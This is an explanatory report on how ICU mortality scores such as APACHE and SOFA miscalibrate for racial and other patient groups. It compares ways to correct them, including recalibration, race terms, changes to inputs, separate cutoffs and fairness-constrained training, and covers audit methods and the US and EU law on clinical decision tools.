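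ASPR TRACIE nonetheless favours individual assessment of prognosis in its advice to clinicians. It says that most scores, including SOFA, perform poorly, and that hospitals should use them only under published or adopted guidelines. That is reasonable when the AUROC is near 0.5, since a triage tier that barely predicts death can't do much to save lives. But individual assessments would need auditing too, which is possible only if doctors record their estimate of each patient's chances of survival before deciding who gets treatment.

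## Ways to correct a score, and what each costs

A hospital or registry that finds a group error can shift every predicted risk by the same amount, build a new model, or choose something in between. More extensive corrections can remove errors that simpler ones leave, but they need more data, and some would also hide a real difference in care. Nearly all the evidence comes from recalculating risks in old records. No trial appears to have tested whether correcting a severity score for one group changes those patients' treatment or survival.

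### Recalibrating for everyone

The correction that takes the least work reuses the two regressions that measure calibration, fitted to all recent patients. The first gives an intercept to add to every logit. The second gives an intercept c and a slope b, so the new logit is c + b × logit(p). Neither changes the score's points or inputs.

Suppose the regression gives an intercept of −0.4. A predicted risk of 36% has a logit of −0.575. Lowering it by 0.4 gives −0.975, which converts back to a risk of 27.4%. The same shift turns a risk of 10% into 7%.

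This can make the overall SMR perfect and leave a gap between groups untouched. Take two groups, D and E, with 1,000 patients each, all with a predicted risk of 36%:

| | Group D | Group E | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 300 | 248 | 548 |
| Predicted deaths before | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| SMR before | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Predicted deaths after | 274 | 274 | 548 |
| SMR after | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

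Group E's SMR is 0.83 times group D's both before and after the correction. Before it, the score predicted too many deaths in both groups, and after it, the score predicts too few in group D. Scaling APACHE IVa to fit the eICU patients would have a similar effect, moving the SMR to about 0.90 for Black patients and 1.02 for white patients. A shared correction narrows a gap only when the error varies with predicted risk and the groups differ in how many patients they have at each level of risk.

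In *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, Endo, Uchino and colleagues (2021) recalibrated APACHE III-j, a later revision of APACHE III, on 33,557 patients from 44 ICUs in Japan. The original equation predicted that 17.0% would die in hospital, but 8.1% did, for an SMR of 0.48. Changing only the intercept brought the SMR to 1.00, improved the Brier score from 0.062 to 0.047, and left the AUROC at 0.915. This change lowered a predicted risk of 36% to about 13%. Refitting the slope as well made little difference because the slope was already 1.02.

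The researchers preferred a third version, which replaces the straight line with a flexible curve and gives each ICU its own intercept. Only this version passed their calibration test. It also removed the excess variation from their funnel plot, a chart that compares each ICU's SMR with the range that chance would explain. Removing that variation may not be an improvement, because if a unit's expected deaths are calculated with its own intercept, poor care raises the expected deaths and pulls the SMR back towards 1. Endo and colleagues want more research on whether the method identifies the right units.

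A recalibrated equation can also be inaccurate for patients unlike those it was refitted on. *Conventional risk prediction models fail to accurately predict mortality risk* tested both Japanese equations on 444 ICU patients with COVID-19, of whom 15.5% died. The original APACHE III-j predicted too many deaths, and the recalibrated version predicted too few.

The Dutch intensive care registry avoids some of this by recalibrating APACHE IV for each calendar year, as Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*. The registry fits a logistic regression of in-hospital death on the logit of the APACHE IV risk, the calendar year and their interaction, which gives each year its own intercept and slope. It fits a separate model for coronary bypass patients because APACHE IV has a separate equation for them.

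Because of the recalibration, Dutch predicted deaths match observed deaths nationally in every year, so the SMR can't show whether Dutch intensive care as a whole is getting better or worse. Differences between units remain. Across 759,498 admissions to 88 ICUs from 2013 to 2023, the median odds ratio between ICUs was 1.21. If two similar patients went to two randomly chosen ICUs, the odds of death would typically be 21% higher in one than in the other. A patient with a 12% risk in one unit would have a 14% risk in the other. Some of this difference may come from care and some from illness that APACHE IV misses. Recalibration doesn't remove either part, and it wouldn't remove a gap between ethnic groups.

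### Recalibrating within groups, or adding race

The direct way to close the gap is to fit a separate correction for each group. In the example above, the registry would lower group D's logits by 0.27 and group E's by 0.53, which would bring both SMRs to 1.00. Adding group membership to the equation has the same effect.

The argument for adjusting a score by patient group is accuracy. Without this adjustment, a doctor who tells a patient in group E that the risk is 27.4% is giving a figure that is too high, and everyone involved could know it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe diabetes models in which leaving out race can deny people a worthwhile test.

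The main objection is that the regression can't separate errors in the score from the effects of unequal care, so it may make bad care the standard. Indigenous Australians have higher adjusted odds of death, and adding Indigenous status to APACHE III could raise the death rate expected for them in hospitals, even if unequal care caused the extra deaths.

Race is also a crude input. The correction for Black patients would apply equally to patients with and without kidney disease, and the registry would have to decide what to do about the many patients whose race nobody recorded. Hermsen and colleagues argue that a triage score for allocating life support can't include race, for practical, political and legal reasons, since it would openly rank one patient above another by race. They want developers to fix the underlying score instead.

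A registry can compare hospitals without a racial term. It could compare each hospital's Black patients with Black patients elsewhere and publish the national racial gap separately. The racial mix of a hospital's patients would then not distort its ranking, and the gap would remain visible.

### What happened when race left the kidney equation

The best-known precedent went in the opposite direction. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, and the standard American equations used to give Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine. The 2009 version raised the estimate by 16%. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, Americans can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls below 20 mL/min/1.73 m², so a Black patient with an estimate of 19 before the adjustment would have had 22 after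 it and would not yet have qualified.

In 2021 a task force from two American kidney organisations recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that leaves out race. The national transplant network made race-neutral estimates compulsory for new registrations in June 2022. Centres also had to adjust the waiting time of Black patients who had joined the list under the old rules.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients eligible for the adjustment at one transplant centre. By April 2024, 109 had gained waiting time under the new equation, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 had gained nothing because the centre lacked the laboratory records to prove when their kidney function had fallen far enough.

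The change also reduced accuracy. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) defends the old equations, arguing that because Black people have higher creatinine on average, the adjustment gave Black and other patients with the same directly measured kidney function the same treatment recommendations. If that is right, a single equation must be inaccurate for at least one of the groups. Williams cites a projection that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. *Retrospective and comparative assessment of MDRD, CKD-EPI, and EKFC equations*, which included 754 intensive care patients, found that the 2021 equation gave higher estimates than the 2009 one and moved 13% of patients to an earlier stage of disease.

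The kidney equation precedent doesn't settle what to do about APACHE. The equation's racial term could delay care for Black patients, whereas one in a triage score would probably bring them care sooner. Researchers can also check a kidney equation against direct measurements of kidney function, but they can't measure how many patients would have died under equal care.

### Changing an input

If the error comes from a particular measurement, developers can change how the score uses it. This change needs no racial term and helps every patient with the same problem, so a white patient with chronic kidney disease gets the same correction as a Black patient with the disease.

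Creatinine is the obvious candidate for correction. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Intensive Care Unit Scoring Systems’ Performance* found 12 studies of patients with existing kidney disease. APACHE, SAPS and SOFA consistently predicted too many deaths among those with end-stage disease. However, most of the studies were small and at high risk of bias, and few covered patients with milder disease, who are a much larger group.

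Developers could drop creatinine, cap the points for it, or score only the change from the patient's usual level. Consider two patients who both arrive with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, which is worth 3 SOFA points, and 4 points from other organs. One has had a creatinine of 3.6 for years. The other's was 0.9 last month. Under Pennsylvania's triage system, 5 points or fewer puts a patient in the top tier:

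| How the score treats creatinine | Long-standing kidney disease | New kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 7, second tier | 7, second tier |
| Capped at 2 points | 6, second tier | 6, second tier |
| Dropped | 4, top tier | 4, top tier |
| Change from usual level | 4, top tier | 7, second tier |

Only the last method separates the two patients. Without creatinine, the score no longer accounts for new kidney failure, which is dangerous.

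Dropping creatinine from a score may reduce its discrimination only slightly in some patients. *Admission creatinine and outcomes in very elderly critically ill patients* found that SOFA had an AUROC of 0.79 both with and without creatinine. Dropping creatinine reduced SOFA's racial miscalibration in the study by Ashana and colleagues, though they didn't report that the error disappeared.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives some support for a cap. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death was highest at a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that, although SOFA gives its maximum kidney points from 5 upwards. The study links this to treatment, because the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. Patients on long-term dialysis might also contribute, since they can have very high creatinine without new kidney disease. If dialysis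 is the explanation, a cap describes the risk of patients who get it, and could make untreated patients look safer than they are when dialysis machines are in short supply.

Scoring the change from a patient's usual level is the most convincing option medically, but it requires an earlier blood test. If the hospital assumes that patients without one previously had normal kidneys, the error will remain for people who rarely see a doctor, who may be the people the correction was meant to help.

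Adding a missing input can help, as it did when Hermsen and colleagues added age to SOFA. But adding age made the prediction worse for patients in the "Other" racial category in the St. Louis hospitals. Among these patients, 15.6% of life-support episodes ended in death or hospice, while SOFA predicted 13.6% without age and 12.3% with it.

Using age is also easier to defend legally than using race, partly because the federal Office for Civil Rights lets a programme use age as a proxy for another characteristic that the programme needs to know and can't practicably measure directly. Hermsen and colleagues argue that a patient's chance of surviving the next few weeks is such a characteristic. No court has tested the office's informal guidance on triage.

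Changing an input corrects a wrong prediction if the developers have correctly identified the cause. Differences in care remain visible because the score still gives patients with the same inputs the same risk, regardless of race.

### Moving the cutoff for one group

A hospital can also leave the score unchanged and use a different cutoff for each group. It flags a patient in group g with score s if s ≥ t_g, where t_g is that group's cutoff. It can choose the cutoffs to equalise, for example, the groups' false negative rates.

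Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA cutoffs for Black patients by two points solely to count wrongly excluded patients. As a policy, this would be the same as subtracting two points from every Black patient's score, so the objections to a racial term apply in full. They are stronger here because the adjustment would directly determine who gets a ventilator. Defenders could fairly reply that the present SOFA rule already treats patients with equal chances of survival unequally. But a two-point allowance would also go to Black patients whose scores were accurate, and some white patients with inflated scores would lose their place.

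Separate cutoffs also have technical drawbacks. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* tried them in models that predict death in hospital. Performance changed little in large groups and got worse in small ones, such as patients under 30, probably because a cutoff chosen from a few patients doesn't suit new patients. Equalising error rates exactly can also require choosing between cutoffs at random for some patients (*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*), which would probably be hard for a hospital to explain to a family.

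Miller and colleagues mention two alternatives that don't depend on a patient's race. A reserve system sets aside some ventilators for categories of patients, such as people from disadvantaged postcodes, and ranks patients only within each category. The United States has used similar systems for donated organs. The second alternative breaks ties with an index of social disadvantage, as the US National Academies proposed for COVID-19 vaccines. Both respond to some communities' greater need for intensive care, which even a perfect score would not address.

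None of these methods corrects a prediction, so the risk that the doctor sees and the expected deaths in the hospital's standardized mortality ratio (SMR) are as wrong as before.

### Re-estimating the score

Recalibration keeps the relative weights of the inputs. Re-estimation fits all the weights again, so it can correct an error in, say, the weight given to a diagnosis. Australia and New Zealand used re-estimation when they replaced APACHE III-j with ANZROD, the Australian and New Zealand Risk of Death model. *Incidence and outcome of adults with diabetic ketoacidosis admitted to ICUs* describes ANZROD as a set of eight equations, one for each major diagnostic group, built from components of APACHE II and III plus extra diagnostic variables.

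ANZROD's developers used 456,605 admissions from 2004 to 2009 and kept a third of them for testing. On the test admissions, ANZROD had an SMR of 1.01 and an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.84 and 0.885 for APACHE III-j. Unlike recalibration, re-estimation also improved the ranking of patients, but it required a registry with hundreds of thousands of records.

It also needs upkeep. ANZICS last recalibrated ANZROD in 2020/21, according to its *Centre for Outcome and Resource Evaluation 2024 Report* (2026). The report gives an SMR of 0.85 for 2023/24, meaning fewer deaths than predicted, but its text describes more deaths than predicted in recent years and suggests recalibrating for that reason. These statements conflict, so even the direction of the drift is unclear.

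One of ANZROD's inputs, whether doctors had limited a patient's treatment, could hide differences in care. Adjusting for it makes sense when the patient was already dying. But if doctors limit treatment too readily for one group, as may have happened to women in Sweden, the model will predict the resulting deaths and the hospital's SMR will look normal.

More varied data are not always necessary to reduce a racial gap. The 40-variable score by Zhu and colleagues nearly closed the gap in SMR between Black and white patients in eICU, although its training data came from a single Boston hospital. It also recorded whether a test result was missing instead of treating it as normal. The cost was a slightly worse ranking:

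| AUROC in eICU | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| New score, 40 variables | 0.859 | 0.859 |

This is encouraging, but nobody designed the score to close the gap, and it might not do so elsewhere. Re-estimation can use only the inputs already in the score. SOFA-2 drew on more data but still has the age errors that Ellen and colleagues found, because it still omits age.

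### Training a new model under fairness constraints

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Fairness-constrained training adds a penalty for inequality:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Training can penalize a gap between patient groups, such as the difference in their false negative rates, with a weight λ (lambda) that sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ trades more predictive accuracy for a smaller gap. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review, reports that such constraints can narrow gaps in false negative rates but may lower overall accuracy or help some minority groups more than others.

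When groups differ in their risk of death, penalizing error rates can make a calibrated model less well calibrated. Penalizing calibration error within groups avoids this conflict. Multicalibration has a similar aim but corrects predictions after training.

Developers can change the training data instead of adding a penalty. Al Noman and colleagues tried reweighting, but the reweighted model missed most deaths. They also tried a gentler method of their own, training a neural network on all patients, then freezing most of it and retraining the final layers on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The typical false positive rate fell from 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, while the network still caught about 80% or more of deaths in each insurance group.

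Making every combination the same size discards data, because each has to be cut to the size of the smallest. In the test data, the smallest combination had 9 of the 4,400 patients. If the training data had the same proportions, the retraining used only about 1,100 of 17,883 stays.

The retrained network's predictions were also far too high. Among white patients, it flagged 74.7% of the 304 who died and 20.6% of the 2,693 who survived. Of the about 782 patients it flagged, 29% died, although it had given each of them a risk of at least 50%. Reweighting may have missed deaths at the 50% cutoff partly because its probabilities were more realistic, since a well-calibrated model will give few patients a risk above 50% when only 11% die.

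Constrained training can equalize error rates across groups but produce predictions that nobody should use as probabilities. Better training may correct a gap that came from a poor model. But if the gap came from a real difference in illness or care, forcing the error rates to match hides that difference inside the model, where it is much harder to find than a separate cutoff or a racial term in an equation.

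## How hospitals and regulators turn these findings into audits

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by analyzing old records, usually from hospitals other than their own. A hospital that relies on a score needs to know how the score performs for its own patients and purpose, and then has to act on what it finds.

### The steps of an audit

1. State what staff use the score for, and who suffers if it is wrong.
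2. Choose the patient groups, the main measure and the largest acceptable gap before calculating any results.
3. Check the data, especially missing test results, coma ratings of sedated patients, patients of unrecorded race, and deaths soon after a transfer.
4. Calculate the measure in each group, with intervals for the differences between groups.
5. Look for causes of any gap, for example by leaving out a suspect measurement or comparing patients within narrow age bands.
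6. Decide whether to keep the score, correct it, limit its use or drop it, and record who decided and why.
7. Repeat the check on a schedule, and whenever the score, the treatment or the way staff record data changes.

Choosing the measure and the limit in advance matters most, because an auditor who calculates ten measures for eight groups before choosing can usually find one that supports whichever conclusion they prefer.

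Suppose a network of hospitals uses APACHE IVa to compare its ICUs by SMR. The main danger is that the model overpredicts deaths among Black patients, which would hide poor care in the units that treat many of them. No decision depends on a score cutoff, so the auditors measure calibration by dividing the SMR of Black patients by that of white patients.

The network decides that an error in the score may lower a unit's SMR by at most 3%. If Black patients account for a share w of a unit's predicted deaths, and the score makes their SMR lower by a fraction g, the unit's SMR falls by w × g. The highest share in any unit is 40%, so the largest acceptable gap is 0.03/0.40, or 7.5%, and the ratio must be at least 0.925. The auditors then find:

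| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 480 | 1,760 |
| Observed deaths | 360 | 1,496 |
| SMR | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The ratio is 0.88, with a rough interval from 0.79 to 0.99. There is probably a gap, but the interval extends to both sides of 0.925, so the auditors can't tell whether the gap exceeds the limit. When they leave out patients with chronic kidney disease, the ratio rises to 0.91, which suggests that creatinine is part of the cause. The network publishes each unit's SMR separately for Black and white patients, stops ranking units on the combined figure, and plans to repeat the audit after two more years.

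The score could pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lay within the limit, so finding no significant gap would not have been enough. Even if the two standardized mortality ratios (SMRs) were identical, the audit would need data that included over 600 deaths among Black patients to meet this standard.

### Matching the measure to the decision

*KAISEN* sets out a similar procedure in five phases: divide patients into groups, measure the gaps, probe their causes, correct the predictions, and monitor for change. It picks the main measure according to what staff do with the prediction:

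| Prediction | Most harmful error | Priority measure |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | A high-risk patient goes home without extra support | False negative rate |
| Sepsis | Staff start treatment late | False negative rate at a fixed rate of alarms |
| Death in hospital | Doctors and families act on a wrong probability | Calibration |

Calibration is a sound choice for auditing mortality predictions, because intensive care doctors may use the predicted probability itself when they allocate beds or talk to families about the aims of treatment.

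However, the procedure doesn't fully follow its own advice. It formally compares only error rates and reports calibration without a test. Its main calibration measure has no sign, so an auditor would need the SMR or the calibration intercept to learn whether predicted risks were too high or too low. The procedure also reports the calibration error in the worst band of predicted risk, which averaged 0.34 across groups, about five times the ordinary calibration error. Some of that is probably chance, because the typical group had only 308 patients to divide among ten bands.

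The developers tested each phase on simulated patients with 16 diseases and 15 social characteristics, which let them plant errors and see whether the audit found them. The results say nothing about real patients, but they expose weaknesses in the method:

- **Small groups.** The study estimates that detecting a five-point gap in error rates takes about 8,000 patients per group. Its own simulations put the chance of detection at that size at 73%, so the usual target of 80% takes nearer 10,000. No group in the benchmark had even 8,000.
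- **Wrong suspects.** The test for causes classified all 144 standard cases correctly. When the developers gave it the wrong input variables to examine, it identified none of 48 planted model errors and reported no material disparity in 36 of them.
- **Corrections that don't carry over.** Recalibrating each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19.

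The study recommends that audits report, beside each result, the smallest gap they could have detected. For age, the average gap was 0.11 and the smallest detectable gap was 0.33, so the lack of any significant finding was very weak evidence against a gap. These detection limits are rough, though. Twelve of the 15 characteristics had average gaps below their limits, yet seven of those twelve had significant gaps in every disease.

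For monitoring, KAISEN uses a running total known as a CUSUM:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + current gap − usual gap − small allowance)

The monitor's total grows when the gap stays above its usual level, and an alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. At the middle of three settings, the monitor detected 40 of 48 planted changes after an average of 3,000 patients and gave 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm limit that works in one hospital may therefore work badly in another. Detection is also slow, since an ICU with 1,000 admissions a year would take three years to see 3,000 patients.

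### Monitoring an intensive care model

van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU*, built group comparisons into the routine monitoring of a real model. The team, from Microsoft and Philips, had developed it to compare ICUs, the same job that APACHE IVa does. Each time the system runs, it lists measures by sex, race and diagnosis next to the overall accuracy.

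The AUROC was 0.92 for both women and men, and ranged from 0.92 to 0.93 across racial groups. It varied much more by diagnosis, from 0.82 for cardiac arrest to 0.96 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a usually treatable complication of diabetes. The team also calculated error rates at a predicted-risk cutoff of 0.05, or 5%. They set no limit on the acceptable gap between groups.

| At a 5% cutoff | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
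|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths the model flagged | 87.5% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| Share of survivors the model flagged | 17.5% | 14.6% | 16.5% |

These rates imply that about 22% of flagged Black patients and 23% of flagged white patients died. The difference is small and in the same direction as in earlier audits of APACHE IVa.

The list leaves out the standardized mortality ratio (SMR), the most important figure for a model that compares ICUs. The overall results imply that 5.5% of patients died and the mean predicted risk was 5.7%, for an SMR of 0.98. The study doesn't report mean predicted risk by race, so readers can't calculate the SMR for any racial group.

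The most original part of the study treats recording habits as a patient group. When staff can't assess a sedated patient's consciousness, some record a coma rating of 3, the worst possible, and others record 15. van Schaik and colleagues therefore compared the 5% of ICUs that recorded a 3 most often with the 5% that did so least often:

| | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors flagged, ICUs with most ratings of 3 | 35.6% | 17.8% |
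| Survivors flagged, ICUs with fewest | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| Deaths missed, ICUs with most ratings of 3 | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Deaths missed, ICUs with fewest | 31.3% | 27.7% |

The new model halved the false alarms in ICUs that often recorded a 3, but it still missed a much larger share of deaths in ICUs that rarely did. Some of the difference may be real, because ICUs that record many 3s may also treat more patients in comas. Any hospital network that uses APACHE could run the same check.

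### Auditing alarms

An early-warning system can detect emergencies equally often in every patient group but give some groups less warning. *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source tool for auditing these systems. For each group, the tool measures the share of emergencies with at least one correct alarm and the time between the first correct alarm and the emergency. It also compares missing measurements and the inputs that most influence the predictions, then produces a report for developers, clinicians and regulators.

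The developers tried it on a model that predicts circulatory failure in a Swiss ICU, using data from 5,086 patients, 1,173 of whom had the condition. The model performed worst for patients admitted with neurological problems. It missed more of their episodes of circulatory failure and warned staff later about the ones it detected. These patients also had higher blood pressure than others, so the definition of circulatory failure, which depends partly on blood pressure, may not suit them. An audit by sex and age alone would not have identified this group.

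The audit also found that the model performed significantly worse for men on most measures, though Hoche and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were small. The statistical significance probably means little, because the tool draws 100 bootstrap samples and then tests them as if they were independent results, the same mistake that undermined Singh and colleagues' p-value. An ordinary bootstrap interval would avoid this mistake.

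None of these measures shows whether an alarm changed anyone's care. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* describes an evaluation of CHARTwatch, a system that warns staff when ward patients are deteriorating. The evaluators compared care and outcomes before and after the system was introduced, by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. A hospital that uses SOFA or APACHE to trigger treatment could make the same comparison.

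### Where tolerances come from

Every audit needs a limit on how large a gap is acceptable, but few explain how they chose theirs. APACHE IVa would easily pass Ellen and colleagues' limit of 0.05 on differences in AUROC, despite its racial gap in calibration. A limit of five percentage points on the error in predicted risk would also miss this gap, which was only about one point.

Software can make a limit look more authoritative than it is. The PyPI page for *FairCareAI*, a free audit package, advertises pass, warning and flag indicators for hospital committees. These labels help people who don't read statistical tables, but the committee needs to know who set the limits behind them and for what use.

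It is better to work back from the harm, as in the hospital network example. For a ventilator rule, the hospital could instead limit how many patients the error would move into a lower tier. Either method still requires a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable, but states it in terms patients and doctors can debate. The audit should also allow a verdict of "not enough data", since a pass/fail system tends to pass the smallest groups by default.

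### What reporting standards ask

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, is one of three sets of guidelines for how researchers should report and judge this kind of work. It applies to prediction models built with either regression or machine learning. Researchers who follow it describe known health inequalities, explain anything they did to make the model fair, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. It would apply to an audit of APACHE III published today, although the score is decades older than the checklist.

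PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study chose its patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis soundly. It uses "risk of bias" to mean flaws that make a study's results unreliable, not a score being wrong for one group. A low risk of bias therefore doesn't mean that the score is fair, though a poor study can make an unfair score look fair.

STANDING Together, also from 2025, recommends that dataset owners document who is included, who is missing and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. It also recommends that developers identify groups at risk of harm in advance and compare performance between them. These steps would help with problems such as the unknown race of some patients in Boston.

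All three make audits more informative, but they don't define how large a gap is acceptable, and following a checklist doesn't ensure that a score is fair.

### American law on using a score

Several laws now cover prediction tools, but they treat old scores very differently:

| Rule | APACHE III | SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on discrimination through decision tools | Applies if the score informs care | Applies if the score informs care |
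| US duty to identify and reduce risks from such tools | Applies, because age is an input | Doubtful |
| US disclosure rule for software developers | Applies if the developer supplies the equation in certified record software | Probably doesn't apply |
| EU AI Act | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

The most direct American rule is section 92.210 of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). It bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes "any automated or non-automated tool", so it covers a score that a nurse adds up on paper.

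Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty covers APACHE III, which gives points for age. SOFA has no input for age, race or sex, though one could argue that its coma scale measures disability. The duty may therefore not cover SOFA, even though its largest known errors come from leaving out age. The general ban on discrimination still applies to SOFA.

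Whether the rule covers a score also depends on how the hospital uses it. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, explains that the rule excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling or staffing. A hospital that uses APACHE only to calculate standardized mortality ratios could argue that the rule excludes this use for the same reason.

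In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2025) suggested that reasonable efforts might include reading published research, asking vendors about inputs, letting staff override a tool, and auditing its performance in real use. The office expected more from large hospitals and said it might consider whether information about a problem was available at the time. Published audits of SOFA and APACHE could count as such information. The office also named crisis standards of care and pulse oximeters as tools to look for, and said it would scrutinize race as an input more than age, which more often has a clinical purpose. The guidance dates from the final days of the previous administration, so the present one may read the rule more narrowly.

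In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity in the same regulations. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision doesn't list this rule, section 92.210, among them and confirms that the remaining provisions are in force.

A change to another civil rights law may weaken it in practice. In July 2026, HHS, the federal health department, ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. A score that ignores race but overstates Black patients' risk is an example. The department says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

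LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 defines racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so it is unclear whether an unintended racial gap alone would still violate section 92.210. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, opposed a similar earlier Justice Department rule, warning that it would make discriminatory effects in healthcare harder to identify and remedy.

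The July rule also makes some corrections riskier by removing a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital with separate SOFA cutoffs for Black patients would already have had difficulty defending them, and the rule makes that harder. Changing how a score treats creatinine avoids the problem.

### Disclosure by software developers

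A separate federal rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that make certified electronic health record systems. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule distinguishes predictive tools, which rely on algorithms or models, from simpler evidence-based ones. The predictive category covers models that learn relationships from data. APACHE III's equation fits because Knaus's team estimated its weights from patient records, but the original SOFA probably doesn't because experts chose its points.

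Developers that supply a predictive tool with their software must disclose details about the tool, often called a model card. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), these details include the tool's intended use and patient population, its known risks, its training data and how it was externally validated. The requirement applies to the developer, so a hospital that calculates APACHE III with its own registry software gets no model card.

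ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), which was still a proposed rule in August 2026, would remove the model card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Model cards can't replace a local audit, but they give hospitals a standard way to learn a tool's inputs, which hospitals need to know to comply with section 92.210. Without the cards, a hospital would have to negotiate with each vendor for that information.

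### State and European law

State laws mostly target AI, a category that a points score doesn't clearly fit. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and bans AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so an audit like those of APACHE IVa would not establish a violation. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in important decisions, including healthcare, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

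The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. This definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a SOFA calculator. Whether it covers APACHE III is less clear because a computer estimated the score's weights, but European Commission guidance from 2025 excludes at least some uses of established methods such as logistic regression. Software that calculates either score for treatment decisions may still need approval as a medical device.

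A machine learning replacement for APACHE III would face much stricter rules. The EU AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the training data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so hospitals would need to check the current date.

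The law can therefore require more of a new model than of an old score that makes larger errors. A hospital that replaced SOFA with a better-calibrated neural network could take on far more legal duties.

### How many hospitals check for bias

American hospitals report testing predictive models less often for bias than for accuracy. Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs*, analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey put the share that tested for bias at about three-quarters. Part of the increase could reflect differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals.

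Both figures rely on hospitals' own accounts, and hospitals that answered "yes" may have done very different amounts of testing. A hospital that compared AUROCs by race once, before installing a model, could truthfully say it had tested for bias.
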